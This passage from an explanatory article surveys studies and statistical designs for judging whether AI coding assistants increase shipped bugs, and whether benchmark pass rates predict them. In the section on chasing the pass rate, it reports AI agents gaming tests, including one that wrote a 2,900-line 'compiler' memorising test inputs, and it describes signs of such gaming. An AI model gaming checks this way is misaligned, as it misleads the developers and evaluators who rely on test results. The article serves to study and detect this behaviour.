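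New Relic also states that AI-generated code "introduces roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues". It links to CodeRabbit's report, which measured what a reviewer found in the code, not what happened when the code ran. Citing both reports for this figure counts the same 470 pull requests twice.

Other surveys have similar results:

- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey by the debugging company Undo. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% said they had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.
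- Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026. One in four reported a complete system outage caused by AI-generated code.
- Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 leaders of operations teams and reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production.

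All four companies sell tools for finding or preventing such problems. That doesn't make the answers false, but respondents recalled incidents and judged the causes themselves. Nobody traced the failures to particular code changes.

The headline percentages would be high even if AI-written code were no worse than human code. In New Relic's survey, two thirds of the leaders said that AI wrote or substantially rewrote 51% to 75% of their organization's weekly code. Suppose an assistant writes 60% of a company's code, and the company has two unrelated failures in six months. If AI and human code are equally reliable, the chance that at least one failure involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

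New Relic's finding that 78% of the leaders saw production incidents increase over the past year is more informative because it describes a change. But the report also says that teams were delivering features faster and deploying more often, and more deployments would produce more incidents even if each deployment were as safe as before.

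## Finding out whether the assistant caused the change in bugs

Bugs can increase after a team adopts an AI coding assistant even if the assistant isn't the cause. To measure the assistant's effect, an evaluator has to estimate how many bugs the same people would have shipped over the same months without it. Nobody can observe that number, so every study substitutes a bug count from somewhere else, such as other developers, other tasks or an earlier period. The accuracy of the result depends on how close that count is to the number it replaces.

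### What else differs between AI-assisted and other code

Confounding occurs when something else affects both where people use the assistant and how many bugs appear. The difficulty of the task is an obvious example. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, says many companies point AI at lower-risk work such as maintenance and backlogs of old bugs. These invented figures show how misleading the raw comparison can then be:

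| | Easy changes that cause bugs | Hard changes that cause bugs | Share of changes that are easy | All changes that cause bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 6% | 24% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Without it | 5% | 20% | 30% | 15.5% |

The assistant makes both kinds of change a fifth more likely to cause a bug, yet the overall bug rate is 38% lower for changes made with it. If developers used it mainly when they were stuck, the comparison would instead make the assistant look worse than it is. Developers who use the assistant can also differ from those who don't, as the early adopters described earlier did.

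Size is harder to adjust for. Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. If those tasks were bigger to begin with, an evaluator should adjust for size. But an assistant may also write 80 lines where a developer would have written 50. Any bugs in the extra 30 lines are part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure, and adjusting for length would remove some of it. It is safer to adjust only for things settled before the assistant started, such as the type of task and a developer's estimate of the effort.

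Hurried review raises the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said each developer had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. If reviewers miss bugs because the assistant produces more code than they can read, those bugs are a result of adopting it, but they don't show that its code is worse than a person's.

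AI tools also find bugs, so a team's reported bugs can rise even when it ships no more of them. In an analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish found that 9.5% of pull requests were linked to bug reports at the highest levels of AI use, compared with a baseline of 7.5%. Jellyfish acknowledges that AI may be causing more bugs, helping teams fix more of them, or both. A team that ships 100 bugs in each of two periods, but finds 60 of them in the first and 75 in the second, will report a 25% increase, close to the 27% increase in Jellyfish's data.

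### Random assignment

The strongest way to deal with all this is to decide at random when the assistant is used. The online shop could list its next 200 tasks and toss a coin for each one before anyone starts work. The toss doesn't depend on how hard a task is or who will do it, so the two groups differ only by luck, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The shop could also randomly assign developers instead of tasks, but a company has far fewer developers than tasks, so luck would affect the comparison more.

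After random assignment, reviewers should treat both groups' changes alike, and the team should search both for bugs with the same tools. Code from one group may also cause bugs in the other. If the assistant writes confusing code and a developer misreads it while doing a task without the assistant, the resulting bug will count against working without it. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other reduces this problem but leaves even fewer units to compare.

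People don't always follow their assignment, either. It is tempting to move a task to the other group when a developer secretly used the assistant, but that brings back the original problem, because developers may cheat mostly on hard tasks. The evaluator should compare the groups as assigned and then correct for the diluted difference:

effect of use = difference between the groups / difference in how often they used the assistant

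If developers used the assistant on 80% of the tasks where they were assigned to use it and on 10% of the others, and the first group of tasks had 2.1 more bugs per 100 changes, the estimated effect of using the assistant is 2.1 / 0.7, or 3 more bugs per 100 changes. This estimate applies to tasks where the assignment changed whether the developer used the assistant. It assumes that the assignment affected bugs only by changing how often developers used the assistant.

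METR randomised tasks in this way in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks, but it measured completion time rather than bugs. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how an assistant affected their work. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026), METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current effect. Such trials are likely to get harder to run as assistants spread, because developers who depend on one may refuse to take part or hold back the tasks they would least like to do without it.

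Random assignment can show an assistant's effect only on the outcomes a trial measures. GitHub's 2024 trial randomly assigned developers to work with or without its assistant, Copilot, and the headline result was whether their code passed a fixed set of unit tests. The trial can show whether Copilot raised the pass rate on that task, but not whether it reduced shipped bugs, because the evaluation stopped at the tests.

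### Trials of quality and maintainability

Some controlled experiments have measured more than speed and passing tests. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports one on maintainability, meaning how easily another developer can change the code later. Maintainability matters for bugs because developers are more likely to make mistakes in code they find hard to follow. The experiment took place in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

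In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. The researchers measured how long this took and scored the code with CodeHealth, which runs from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of code smell.

Neither measure differed significantly between code written with and without AI. A further analysis suggested that any benefit of AI was small at most and very uncertain. The results hinted that code from habitual AI users scored slightly better on CodeHealth.

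The study randomized only which solution each new developer received, so the people extending AI-assisted code should have been about as skilled as the others. But Borg and colleagues describe the first-phase results as observational. If stronger developers were more likely to use AI in that phase, their skill could have hidden a harmful effect of the assistant, and it could also explain the hint about habitual users. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, though the team registered its plan in advance and the result doesn't particularly favor AI tools or their critics.

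Bad code also has little time to build up when the task is one feature in one application. The trial is decent evidence that the assistants of 2024, which mostly completed code or answered questions, didn't make code much harder to maintain on tasks of that size. It didn't measure what happens after an agent has worked on a codebase for a year.

Borg and colleagues also summarise a six-week experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 people solved algorithmic problems in Python. Participants with Copilot finished 42.3% faster on average, and their code had fewer bugs and code smells. This evidence is more directly about bugs, but the problems were self-contained exercises, with no users to report bugs and no existing code that a change could break.

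A small trial can be inconclusive even when it is randomized. Google randomly assigned 96 of its developers to do a C++ task with or without AI features, and those with the features were 21% faster. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. Shipped bugs are much rarer than minutes spent working, so a trial that measured bugs instead of time would need to be far larger.

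### Staggered rollout

Most companies won't withhold an assistant from half their developers for long, but many roll it out to a few teams at a time. The teams still waiting can then show what would have happened without it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in bugs among the waiting teams from the change among the teams that got the assistant.

In this invented example, some teams get the assistant on July 1 and the rest wait until January. The figures are bugs per 100 changes:

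| | January to June | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got the assistant in July | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Teams still waiting | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| Difference | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences puts the assistant's effect at 1 extra bug per 100 changes. Comparing the first group before and after would give 4, but that includes a rise of 3 that the waiting teams also had without the assistant. Comparing the two groups only in the second half of the year would give 3, because the first group already had 2 more bugs per 100 changes than the second.

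This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The groups can start at different levels, because a constant difference cancels out, such as the first group always being a bit more careless. But if the first group got the assistant in July because it was about to rebuild the payment system, its bugs would have risen anyway, and the estimate will wrongly count that rise as an effect of the assistant.

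Nobody can test the assumption directly, but an evaluator can check whether the groups' bug rates were moving together before the rollout, and should doubt the assumption if they weren't. The result also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number or the same percentage. In the example, the waiting teams' rate rose by 3, or 37.5%. Adding 3 to the assistant teams' earlier rate gives an expected rate of 13 without the assistant, so the actual rate of 14 is about 8% higher than expected. Adding 37.5% instead gives an expected rate of 13.75, so the actual rate is only about 2% higher. Evaluators should state in the evaluation plan which version they will use.

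Rolling out the assistant in waves can also mislead researchers if they use earlier adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose the assistant adds 1 bug per 100 changes in a team's first six months of use and 3 per 100 in the next six, as confusing code accumulates, and nothing else changes. When the second wave of teams adopts the assistant, its bug rate rises by 1 per 100 changes, while the first wave's rises by another 2 over the same months. Subtracting the first wave's increase from the second's gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the assistant seems to prevent bugs even though it is causing them in every team. With older statistical methods, researchers could make this comparison without noticing. Newer methods compare adopters only with teams that have not yet adopted the tool.

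A company that intends to give everyone the assistant can randomize the order in which teams get it. This takes almost no extra effort and makes the parallel-trends assumption much more likely to hold, because managers no longer choose which teams go first.

### Defects at a Chinese carmaker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, applied difference-in-differences to the internal development logs of a large Chinese carmaker that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. Unlike most studies of this kind, theirs used recorded defects as the outcome. Adoption did not significantly reduce defect density (usually defects per thousand lines of code), and the defects that did occur were more severe.

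Average severity can rise without any increase in the number of severe bugs. If a team would have had 100 bugs, 20 of them severe, and an assistant prevents 20 of the minor ones, the severe share rises from 20% to 25%. The team is still better off, because it has fewer minor bugs and the same number of severe ones.

That explanation could fit only half of the carmaker's results. When developers used the assistant to complete code, defect density was lower and severity higher, as in the example. When they asked it questions in a chat, both were higher, so severe defects probably became more common per line.

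Even so, it would be premature to tell developers to stop using the chat. People often use code completion when they know what they want to write and open a chat when they don't, so they may be using chat for harder problems. The company's rollout can help separate the effect of adoption from other changes over time, but it doesn't control which feature developers choose for each task.

As with any count per line, an unchanged defect density would still mean more defects in total if the carmaker's developers wrote more code.

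### More code at hundreds of companies

A much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), uses data from Jellyfish's customers to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended heavily on steps such as security approval and small pilots, which take longer at some companies for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, but a company might also speed up these steps just as it starts a major project. Its output and its bugs would then have risen even without the tools.

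The August version of the paper covered 718 companies. It attracted press coverage in October, including Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Chen and Stratton revised the paper again on November 14, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the new results. These are the estimated effects of adopting coding agents:

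| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data ends | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

Review time runs from submission to merging in the August version and to approval in the November version. "Issues" here are items in Jira, a task-tracking program. A company resolves an issue when the finished work goes into use.

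The October headline is therefore slightly out of date. In August, the paper ruled out an output increase of more than 12%, but the November estimate is higher. The five extra months of data may have captured better agents or more practised users, though the set of companies also changed. The main pattern did not change, since code still grew about three times as much as finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in releases. In four app marketplaces, it found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

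Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer after companies adopted agents, with an estimate slightly below zero. If pull requests per developer rose by the full 35.7%, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter.

Reviewing also increased, so the flat bug count does not show that agents write better code than people. According to Slashdot's account of the August version, the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and 14% more of the workforce took part in reviewing. Woodruff thinks reviewers caught the extra faults and sent them back. If so, the flat bug count reflects the combined effect of the agents and the extra reviewing. A company that adopted the same agents without the extra reviewing might get a much worse result.

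Woodruff also reasonably cautions that companies that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 interviews did include a report of outages from AI-written code, after which the company began to require senior approval for such code.

### Matched projects

When there is no rollout to study, a researcher can compare projects that adopted the assistant with similar projects that never did. Matching makes the groups alike in whatever the researcher measured, but they can still differ in other ways, such as the developers' experience or the difficulty of the work. The Python study described earlier used a simple form of matching by taking human and agent pull requests from the same repositories and quarter.

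In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) combined matching with difference-in-differences to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for Cursor configuration files and dated each project's adoption from the first change to such a file. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

To find comparable projects, the researchers calculated propensity scores, which are estimates of how likely a project was to adopt the tool, given what was known about it beforehand. They based the scores on the project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months, and its earlier history, so that a growing project would match another growing one. For each adopter, they looked for three non-adopters with similar scores and the same main programming language, and ended up with 1,380 distinct projects.

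In a pair of one adopter and one non-adopter, the adopter had the higher score 83% to 91% of the time. He and colleagues present this as a strength, and it shows that the score captured real differences. But it also means that typical non-adopters were quite unlike adopters, so the matches had to come from an unusual minority of non-adopters. The adopters and matched projects did follow similar trends in the months before adoption, which is somewhat reassuring.

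These are the average effects after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, and they were larger in projects where Cursor users made most of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

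In a second analysis, the researchers held the size of the codebase constant and found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The 30% increase in warnings is the relevant figure for a maintainer who has to deal with all of them. The second analysis is more useful for judging whether Cursor's code attracts more warnings than the same amount of other code.

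None of these outcomes is a count of bugs, and earlier evidence suggests that warnings are a poor substitute for counting bugs. The projects were also small, with a median of three contributors. At least a quarter had no more than one, so there was often little or no review by other people. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already doing, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

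### Before and after

The weakest design compares a team's bugs before and after it got the assistant. It keeps the people and the codebase roughly the same, but it assumes that nothing else affecting bugs changed at the same time. A team that adopts an assistant after an unusually bad quarter will probably improve anyway, because the next quarter is likely to be closer to normal.

A before-and-after comparison can make a wider trend look like an effect of AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Compared with that group, developers who worked with agents tested slightly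 more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer.

Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI too, though. Awan could detect only agents that leave a trace, and many don't. Honeycomb, a software company, found that one of its heaviest users of Claude Code had no commits labelled as AI-written, despite 22 sessions in 30 days. If developers in the comparison group were also using assistants, AI could have caused part of the "wider trend", and subtracting that trend would hide that part of AI's effect.

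Honeycomb's own figures have the other weakness of this design. Its pull requests peaked at 70 a day, but the company says it was reorganising at the same time. In January 2026, its founders set a new AI-first strategy, and teams moved towards building new things from scratch, where AI helps most. Any change in bugs over those months could come from the assistant, the reorganisation or the new kind of work.

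A team that can only compare bugs before and after adoption can still make the comparison more convincing. It should plot bugs month by month for at least several months on each side, since a steady rise that began before adoption is hard to blame on the assistant. It should also count bugs in code written before the assistant arrived. If the team starts finding more of those too, it has probably got better at finding bugs or gained more users to report them.

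### Why the results differ

These studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. He and colleagues used a tool to score projects that accumulated code over months, and found much more complex code. Borg and colleagues timed people extending a single feature, and found that the next developer had no more trouble with AI-assisted code. Complexity may slow people down only after it has built up, or the score may penalise code that developers don't find difficult, but neither study shows which explanation is right.

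The setting probably matters as well. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, colleagues were available to review the extra code and spent more time doing so. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so fewer people could check the code. That could explain why the Cursor study found a lasting rise in warnings while Chen and Stratton found no rise in bug reports, although warnings might have risen at the companies too. It may also explain why reviews got longer at those companies, while Awan found that they got shorter in public repositories.

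The effect of differences in the tools is harder to judge. Borg and colleagues tested assistants from late 2024, the Cursor data ends in August 2025, and Chen and Stratton's latest data runs to August 2026. Newer agents may well write better code, but these studies can't show whether they do, because no two of them measured the same outcome with an older and a newer tool. Statistical design explains less of the variation in results, because Zhang, He, and Chen and Stratton all used versions of difference-in-differences.

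The results from the carmaker and from Jellyfish's customers may not conflict, because the number of bug reports per developer can stay level while the bugs become more severe.

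## Comparing two assistants on passed tests and shipped bugs

One AI coding assistant may complete more tasks while another causes fewer bugs per change. To choose between them, a company has to decide how many extra completed tasks would make up for one extra bug.

### What a bug has to cost

Suppose a company assigns 1,000 tasks to assistant A and 1,000 comparable ones to assistant B. It grades the results with held-out tests, merges every change that passes, and monitors each merged change for 180 days.

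| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass and merge | 800 | 700 |
| Merged changes that prove to have a bug | 64 (8%) | 35 (5%) |
| Sound changes | 736 | 665 |

A delivers 71 more sound changes than B, but also 29 more bugs. B is the better choice if the harm from a bug is more than 71/29, or about 2.4, times the value of a sound change; below that ratio, A is better.

If a sound change saves a developer two hours and a bug takes three hours to deal with, A saves a net 1,280 hours and B saves 1,225. If a bug takes ten hours, A saves 832 and B saves 980.

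This calculation assumes a faulty change is worth nothing, which is often too harsh. The online shop's faulty rule still gave free shipping to nearly everyone who should have had it. If faulty changes are worth as much as sound ones once somebody has fixed them, A delivers 100 more useful changes and 29 more bugs, and the break-even rises to 3.4.

The tasks that the assistants failed can also lead to bugs. If developers do those tasks by hand and 10% of their changes cause bugs, A's total rises by 20 to 84 and B's by 30 to 65. A then saves the developers 100 more tasks than B but results in 19 more bugs, so B is better only if a bug costs more than 5.3 times as much as doing a task by hand.

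### How many changes the comparison needs

The number of merged changes needed per assistant to tell two bug rates p₁ and p₂ apart is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for 95% confidence, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 8% and 5%, n is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 merged changes per assistant. At the pass rates above, A would need about 1,320 tasks to reach that number, and B about 1,510.

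The example is therefore too small, since 800 and 700 merged changes give only about a 66% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap does exclude zero, running from 0.5 to 5.5 points, but the interval for the break-even ratio of a bug's cost to a change's value runs from about 0.8 to 8.9. A company can safely choose B if a bug costs it 20 times what a change is worth, but if the ratio is three, it can't tell which assistant is better.

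Even this assumes that every change is independent, when some developers write clearer requests or check the results more carefully than others. If each developer uses only one assistant, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of changes per developer and ρ is the correlation between changes by the same developer. With 20 changes per developer and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The company would need about 2,060 merged changes from 103 developers for each assistant. In the example, the interval for the gap would widen to −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the two assistants might be equally buggy.

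It is cheaper to randomise by task, so that every developer uses both assistants and the evaluator can compare them within each developer's work.

Differences between developers can be much larger than a correlation of 0.05 suggests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between pull requests by the same developer in whether they merged within seven days. With 20 pull requests per developer, that would multiply the required number of pull requests by nine. The correlation for bugs may well be lower. Comparing assistants across all developers can also mislead. In Hua's data, pull requests naming Claude Opus 4.8 merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming the stronger Claude Fable 5, but within the same developer and repository, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

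Detecting a difference in rarer bugs also takes more merged changes. If the company stops watching when only 40% of the bugs have surfaced, it will see rates of 3.2% and 2% and need about 2,750 merged changes per assistant to tell them apart. To distinguish severe-bug rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would need about 4,700. These figures don't include the design effect.

### When a pass rate can stand in for shipped bugs

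Few teams can wait for thousands of merged changes, so it would be convenient if the pass rate could replace the bug count. To do that, the pass rate has to predict shipped bugs across assistants and keep predicting them as new versions come out. Raising the pass rate also has to reduce bugs.

A pass rate could meet the first two conditions for years without meeting the last. Suppose each new model is better than the previous one at everything, so pass rates rise while bug rates fall. A vendor then trains its next model on tasks very similar to the benchmark's. The pass rate rises again, but the bug rate may not change, because the earlier drop in bugs came from general improvement and not from passing more tests.

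*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains a stricter condition that statisticians have for replacing a late outcome with an early one. Once the early result is known, the treatment must give no further information about the late outcome. For coding assistants, changes that pass the tests should be equally likely to have bugs whichever assistant wrote them. The example fails this condition because 8% of A's passing changes had bugs, compared with 5% of B's.

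Checking a stand-in measure requires many past comparisons in which both outcomes are known. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes such a check at Netflix, which used 200 experiments with 1,098 test groups. No comparable record exists for coding assistants. At Netflix, predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the results at 63 days 95% of the time. But precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on those predictions would have been a mistake.

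A company that compares assistants regularly can start building one by writing down, before each comparison, the bug rates it expects from the pass rates, then checking them once the watching period ends. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) similarly fixed its predictions of AI assistant usage before any users saw the new versions.

Early bugs may be a better proxy for long-run bugs than passed tests are. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes multiplying a short-run effect by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run one. A team could apply this method to a 90-day bug count, as long as both assistants' bugs surface at the usual speed.

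### What studies have found

No published study seems to have measured both held-out pass rates and shipped bugs for the same assistants and tested whether one predicts the other. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that AI companies had used for recent models. Of the eight with enough information to analyse, seven reported pass rates. Berndt and colleagues call for evidence that scores predict related outcomes before anyone treats the scores as measures of general coding ability.

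Hua's study comes closest to comparing two assistants on both passed tests and shipped bugs. On June 12, 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua followed 297 of the developers who switched before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

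Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also examined five cases in which developers upgraded to a model that scored 5 to 18 points higher on benchmarks. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0), so the benchmark gains didn't clearly help even with the projects' own checks.

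This is good evidence that benchmark gains don't necessarily lead to more merged work, but it is weak evidence about bugs. Developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished.

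Hua counted reverts within 30 days and found a rate of 0.30% for pull requests naming either model. But only 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests were reverted. By the sample-size formula, detecting a drop from 0.3% to 0.15% would take about 15,600 merged pull requests per model. Hua's data also can't be used to identify bugs that developers fixed without a revert.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that older models could already do. If so, a higher score on hard benchmark tasks would make little difference to the bugs an assistant ships in everyday changes.

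Microsoft has compared benchmark scores with what users did. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 randomised experiments with different versions of Copilot's inline suggestions. Scores on one benchmark, which used unit tests to grade completions several lines long, had rank correlations of only 0.07 to 0.36 with how much accepted code users kept. Users tended to dismiss more suggestions from versions that scored higher on another benchmark, perhaps because those versions made more suggestions. None of the correlations was significant after adjustment for the number tested, but this is weak evidence against a link because most of them used only eight to ten experiments. Users can also keep code that has a bug, so the amount they keep doesn't directly measure shipped bugs.

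How well a benchmark predicts real-world results can depend heavily on the score used. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked AI code-review tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests and again on how developers responded to them in real projects. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile (a rank correlation of 0.69), but showed no agreement on F1, which combines precision with the share of known problems found (−0.05). A benchmark may not predict bugs even if one of its scores predicts something else, such as how developers respond to comments.

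Some real data exists across assistants, but it covers merges instead of pass rates. In Kraishan's counts, developers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 65% of Cursor's, 59% of Claude Code's, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Agents with higher merge rates tended to have fewer apparent reverts, with a rank correlation of 0.8. With only five agents, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The projects and tasks also differed between agents, and the revert measure partly reflects how busy the files were.

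The ranking can also depend on the unit of measurement. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, the model that passed the most tests had the most static-analysis findings per passing task. But it had the fewest findings per thousand lines of code, and by that measure the five models ranked in the same order as by pass rate, from 19.5 findings for the model that passed the most tests to 32.5 for the one that passed the fewest.

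In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) studied more than 14,000 defects in C/C++ and Java systems. Bugs found after release were concentrated in older code that developers changed often, and they usually needed longer and more complex fixes than bugs found earlier. A benchmark of small, self-contained tasks may include little of this older, frequently changed code, which is one reason to doubt that benchmarks predict shipped bugs well.

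### How chasing the pass rate breaks the link

Letting an assistant retry until the tests pass can raise its pass rate without improving the assistant. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that retrying can't make the tests any better at rejecting wrong code. Every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass.

Suppose an assistant works on 500 easy tasks, which it gets right on 90% of attempts, and 500 hard tasks, which it gets right on 10%. All correct code passes the tests, and so does 10% of wrong code.

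| | One attempt per task | Repeated until the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that pass | 550 | 1,000 |
| Correct changes | 500 | 758 |
| Wrong changes that pass | 50 | 242 |
| Share of passing changes that are wrong | 9% | 24% |

Nearly all the new wrong changes come from the hard tasks, where the assistant is almost as likely to produce a wrong solution that passes the tests as a correct one. The team gains 258 correct changes and 192 faulty ones, so retrying is worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty change is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a correct one. In experiments with short programming exercises, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten when wrong solutions carried a penalty.

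Letting an agent keep revising its code against visible tests has a similar problem. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and held-out test results over successive revisions. More revising did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often widened. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

An evaluator should therefore be suspicious if self-generated or visible tests keep passing while held-out tests fail. That pattern doesn't prove gaming, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) also notes, so somebody still has to read the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of gaming, such as code that treats a test's sample inputs or file names as special cases. In the shop's code, an obvious sign would be a condition that made shipping free only when the total was exactly 80.

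Another warning sign is a pass rate that rises while the bug rate stays flat. If B's pass rate rose from 70% to 80% and 5% of its merged changes still had bugs, it would deliver 95 more bug-free changes and only 5 more buggy ones. The company would be right to welcome that, but not to advertise the new version as less buggy. If the number of bug-free changes also stayed flat, the higher pass rate would probably reflect retries, familiar tasks or weaker tests.

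### What to report

A report on two assistants can fit the main results into one table. This one uses the example, with invented figures for the hand-checked samples and for severity:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pass rate, 1,000 tasks each | 80% (77–82%) | 70% (67–73%) |
| Estimated wrong acceptances, from 100 passing changes checked by hand | 12% (7–20%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| Merge rate, as a share of all tasks | 80% | 70% |
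| Bugs per 100 merged changes within 180 days | 8.0 (6.3–10.1) | 5.0 (3.6–6.9) |
| Severe bugs per 100 merged changes within 180 days | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) |
| Total bugs | 64, of which 8 severe | 35, of which 7 severe |

The brackets give 95% intervals that assume the changes are independent. If each developer had used only one assistant and had 20 merged changes, with a correlation of 0.05 between changes by the same developer, the intervals for bugs would be about 40% wider. The merge rate equals the pass rate here only because the company merged everything that passed. In most projects, reviewers would reject some of those changes.

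For both assistants, the estimated share of wrong acceptances is higher than the bug rate. Some faults may not have surfaced within 180 days, or the reviewers may have objected to things that users never notice. The samples are small enough that the difference could also be due to chance.

Of A's 29 extra bugs, 28 are minor. A company that can fix minor bugs cheaply might prefer A, even if the average bug costs it more than 2.4 times what a sound change is worth. But A shipped only eight severe bugs and B seven, so their true rates of severe bugs could differ by about one per 100 merged changes in either direction. A company that handles payments or medical records would need a much larger comparison before relying on these counts.
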